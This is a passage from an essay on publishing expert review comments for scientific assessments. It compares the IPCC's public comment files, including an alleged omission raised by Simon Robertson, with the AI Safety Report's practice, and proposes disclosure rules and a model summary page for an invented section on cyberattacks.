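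The files also differ in format. The IPCC's file of general comments on the whole volume has no separate column for affiliation. The IPCC (2022) lists the expert reviewers in an annex to the published volume, but a reader would have to look up each name there.

### An alleged gap in the public files

An incomplete published record can mislead. Simon Robertson of UNSW Sydney, a lead author of Chapter 3, alleges that the IPCC left out comments by a senior member of the Working Group.

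Robertson (2025), in *Blurred boundaries at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, criticised the chapter for relying on integrated assessment models, which are large computer models of the economy, energy use and emissions. In support, he cited review comments by Diana Ürge-Vorsatz, a vice-chair of the Working Group on cutting emissions. By his account, she had objected that the chapter made too little use of its authors from other disciplines. He described her comments as "publicly available".

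In July 2026, Robertson (2026) posted an addendum to the article in an online discussion group, after someone pointed out to him that her comments were missing from the public file. He uploaded the public version and a spreadsheet that he said he had taken from the IPCC's internal document system while he was a lead author. According to Robertson, the spreadsheet includes replies to her comments from Roberto Schaeffer, one of the chapter's two coordinating lead authors. If that is right, the authors dealt with her comments, which were left out later, when the IPCC published the file.

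When Robertson wrote the 2025 article, he believed that anyone could read the comments, so the article does not confirm the gap, but it does fit his account of learning about it afterwards. In April 2026, the IPCC's page listed a comment file for the chapter and carried no notice of missing comments, but Robertson had not yet made his allegation public. He puts the IPCC's "processing error" in quotation marks and gives no source, so it is unclear whether he is quoting an official or being sarcastic. No IPCC explanation or independent comparison of the two files has turned up.

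Robertson was already in dispute with the people running the assessment, and had complained in an open letter of April 2022 that they had changed "the rules of the game" to suit the modellers. The dispute is a reason to check his claim carefully, but it doesn't make the claim false. Staff could have lost the comments by accident while merging spreadsheets. The IPCC probably didn't exclude its own officials' comments as a matter of policy, because the public file includes one by Andreas Fischlin, a vice-chair of another Working Group.

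An outsider could not spot a missing comment from the numbering, because the numbering already has gaps. Van Berkel's first three rows, for example, are numbered 16741, 16743 and 16745. A better test would be to count the rows in all the files for the volume's first draft and compare the total with the 21,703 comments the IPCC reports. A lower total would show that comments are missing, but a matching total would prove little if staff counted the comments after some had been removed.

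An AI assessment could prevent such disputes with little work. The Secretariat could number comments consecutively as they arrive, publish the total for each section, and send all reviewers their own rows of the comment file to check before releasing it.

### What the AI reports disclose

The 2026 AI Safety Report names its reviewing companies, civil society groups and informal reviewers, but does not include their comments or the writers' replies. No separate release of comments or replies has been found for that edition, the Key Updates or either version of the first report.

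This doesn't show that the Secretariat has decided against publication. The writers may not have written replies, since the 2024 rulebook did not require them. The Secretariat may have sent replies privately, or may plan to release them. There also appears to be no statement that the comments are confidential.

The evidence about the UN panel is a little stronger. In July 2026, Tucker and colleagues asked the panel to publish its responses to expert feedback, along with meeting summaries, records of deliberation and the evidence it had received. The panel had probably not published these documents by then, and it is unclear whether it has released anything since. It may also have had few outside comments to release, because it had not yet consulted widely.

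Both bodies could clear this up in a sentence. If the Secretariat wrote "We received 3,900 comments and will not publish them", readers would at least know that a record exists and that someone had decided to withhold it.

Readers of a comment file also need to know about reviewers' interests. Tucker and colleagues compare how scientific bodies handle declarations of interest by their own members. The European Medicines Agency puts each member's declaration in a searchable database. The IPCC publishes reviewers' comments but keeps its members' declarations confidential and has a committee review them. This is a bigger problem in AI, where a reviewer with a university address may also advise a developer or own shares in one. Adding a column to the file for paid work and investments in AI would deal with this.

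### Who should see the comments

The organisers of an AI report could choose among four arrangements.

| Arrangement | What outsiders can check | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | Every reply, and whether companies or governments got the changes they asked for | Some reviewers may hold back |
| Release without names | Every reply, but not whose objections succeeded | Readers may guess who wrote a comment |
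| Summary of major issues | How the writers handled the most serious objections | Readers depend on whoever chooses the objections |
| Confidentiality | Only that somebody certified the review | Outsiders cannot trace how an error got through |

The InterAcademy Council kept the review of its own critique of the IPCC confidential. If someone found a serious mistake in the critique, no outsider could investigate it the way the Council's committee investigated the glacier error. But the Council had only 12 reviewers and appointed two monitors. Confidentiality is much riskier for the AI Safety Report, which has about 175 reviewers and lists no monitor.

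The usual argument for confidentiality is that people are more candid in private. A young researcher may not want to tell a Turing Award winner publicly that he has misread a study, and an employee of an AI company may not want to contradict the company. The IPCC's experience is mildly reassuring. Reviewers knew that the IPCC would publish their comments, yet the number of comments more than doubled between the Fourth and Sixth Assessments, and people like van Berkel were blunt under their own names. But it is impossible to tell from the files who kept quiet. AI reviewers probably have more reason to be careful than IPCC reviewers, since many of them work for the companies they discuss or may want to one day.

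Removing every name would protect individual reviewers, but it would also hide lobbying. If a developer asked for a milder description of its own model and got it, the public should be able to find out. Companies and governments that comment as institutions should therefore always be named. Individuals could ask the Secretariat to print only the type of organisation they work for. Some would still be identifiable, for example because they cite their own unpublished papers.

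Publication may also make the writers less candid. A writer who expects hostile readers has a reason to reply only "Taken into account". A private exchange might be franker, but a monitor who can send back empty replies would help while keeping the record public.

A company might support its comment with confidential test results for a model it has not released. The IPCC has faced a similar problem with modellers. Robertson's article quotes Jim Skea, then a co-chair of an IPCC working group, who suggested that some teams had worried about exposing assumptions such as technology costs. Robertson argues that scenarios are unfit to guide governments if their inputs are secret. That standard would be too strict for AI reviewers, because a company may be the first to know that one of its safeguards has failed, and writers would be foolish to ignore the warning.

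A reasonable rule would let a company mark part of a comment as confidential, but would not let the writers use that part to soften a finding about the company's products. The company may occasionally be right and still not get the finding changed, but it can publish its evidence at any time.

Publishing a reviewer's comment could sometimes do more harm than the omission it points out. For example, a biologist might note that a draft on biological weapons overlooks the step where AI would help an attacker most. The Secretariat should remove the sensitive passage but keep the comment's row in the published file, with "withheld on security grounds" in place of the missing text. It should also remove the same information from any draft it releases. A monitor, advised by a specialist, should approve each removal, because the label could otherwise be used to hide embarrassing criticism. The published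 file should include the number of comments withheld.

Releasing all the comments and responses need not delay the report, because staff can prepare the file afterwards. At a minute a comment, screening 4,200 comments for secrets and personal information would take 70 hours, or about two weeks for one person. Reviewers would need another week or two to check their own rows in the file. When it publishes the report, the Secretariat should announce a release date for the file, perhaps two months later, because staff will soon be busy with the next edition.

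Journalists and campaigners may also quote deleted sentences from a draft as if they were findings. A warning like the one on the IPCC's page will stop only careful people. But an article about a sentence deleted after a company complained may be fair, and the published reply lets readers judge whether the company had a good argument.

On balance, the AI Safety Report should publish its reviewers' comments in full, with these exceptions. It should start with its next edition, because reviewers of earlier editions may have assumed their comments would stay private. It should tell everyone it invites to review the next edition the rules before they write anything.

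### A model summary page

Few officials would read thousands of rows, so a short summary is useful even alongside a full release. If 4,200 comments were spread evenly over the 16 sections of an edition like the 2026 one, each section would get about 263, including five on major issues. One page per section would cover those five. The page below is for an invented section on cyberattacks.

**AI and cyberattacks: how we handled the main objections**

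Reviewers sent 263 comments on this section. Five raised major issues, 152 raised other points of substance and 106 concerned wording. Nine specialists read the whole section, and two of them work for companies it discusses.

| Objection | Raised by | Decision | What we did and why |
|---|---|---|---|
| The draft stated that AI tools have increased attacks on hospitals. Both studies count only reported attacks, and reporting became compulsory in several countries during those years. | A university researcher | Accepted | The sentence now refers to reported attacks. We added a third study, which finds no clear increase, and corrected the executive summary. |
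| The draft stated that criminals are adopting AI faster than the people defending against them. Our customers already use AI to repair security flaws. | Companies C and D, in identical comments | Partly accepted | We added the companies' figures and named them as the source. We kept the sentence because two independent surveys support it. |
| The paragraph on attacks by governments is political. Delete it. | Country B's nominee | Rejected | The paragraph rests on four public investigations, which the nominee did not dispute. The nominee's dissent note is below the paragraph. |
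| Withheld on security grounds. | A security specialist | Accepted | We removed a technical detail from the text. |
| All the evidence comes from rich countries. | Two civil society groups | Unresolved | We found no reliable figures for poorer countries. The section now opens with a warning that its conclusions may not apply there. |

As monitors, we chose these five objections from the original comments and read the full replies. We sent back the second reply once because it gave no reason for keeping the sentence. We agreed that the fourth comment should stay private.

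The writers could assemble such a page from their response table in an hour or two, so all 16 could come out on the same day as the report.
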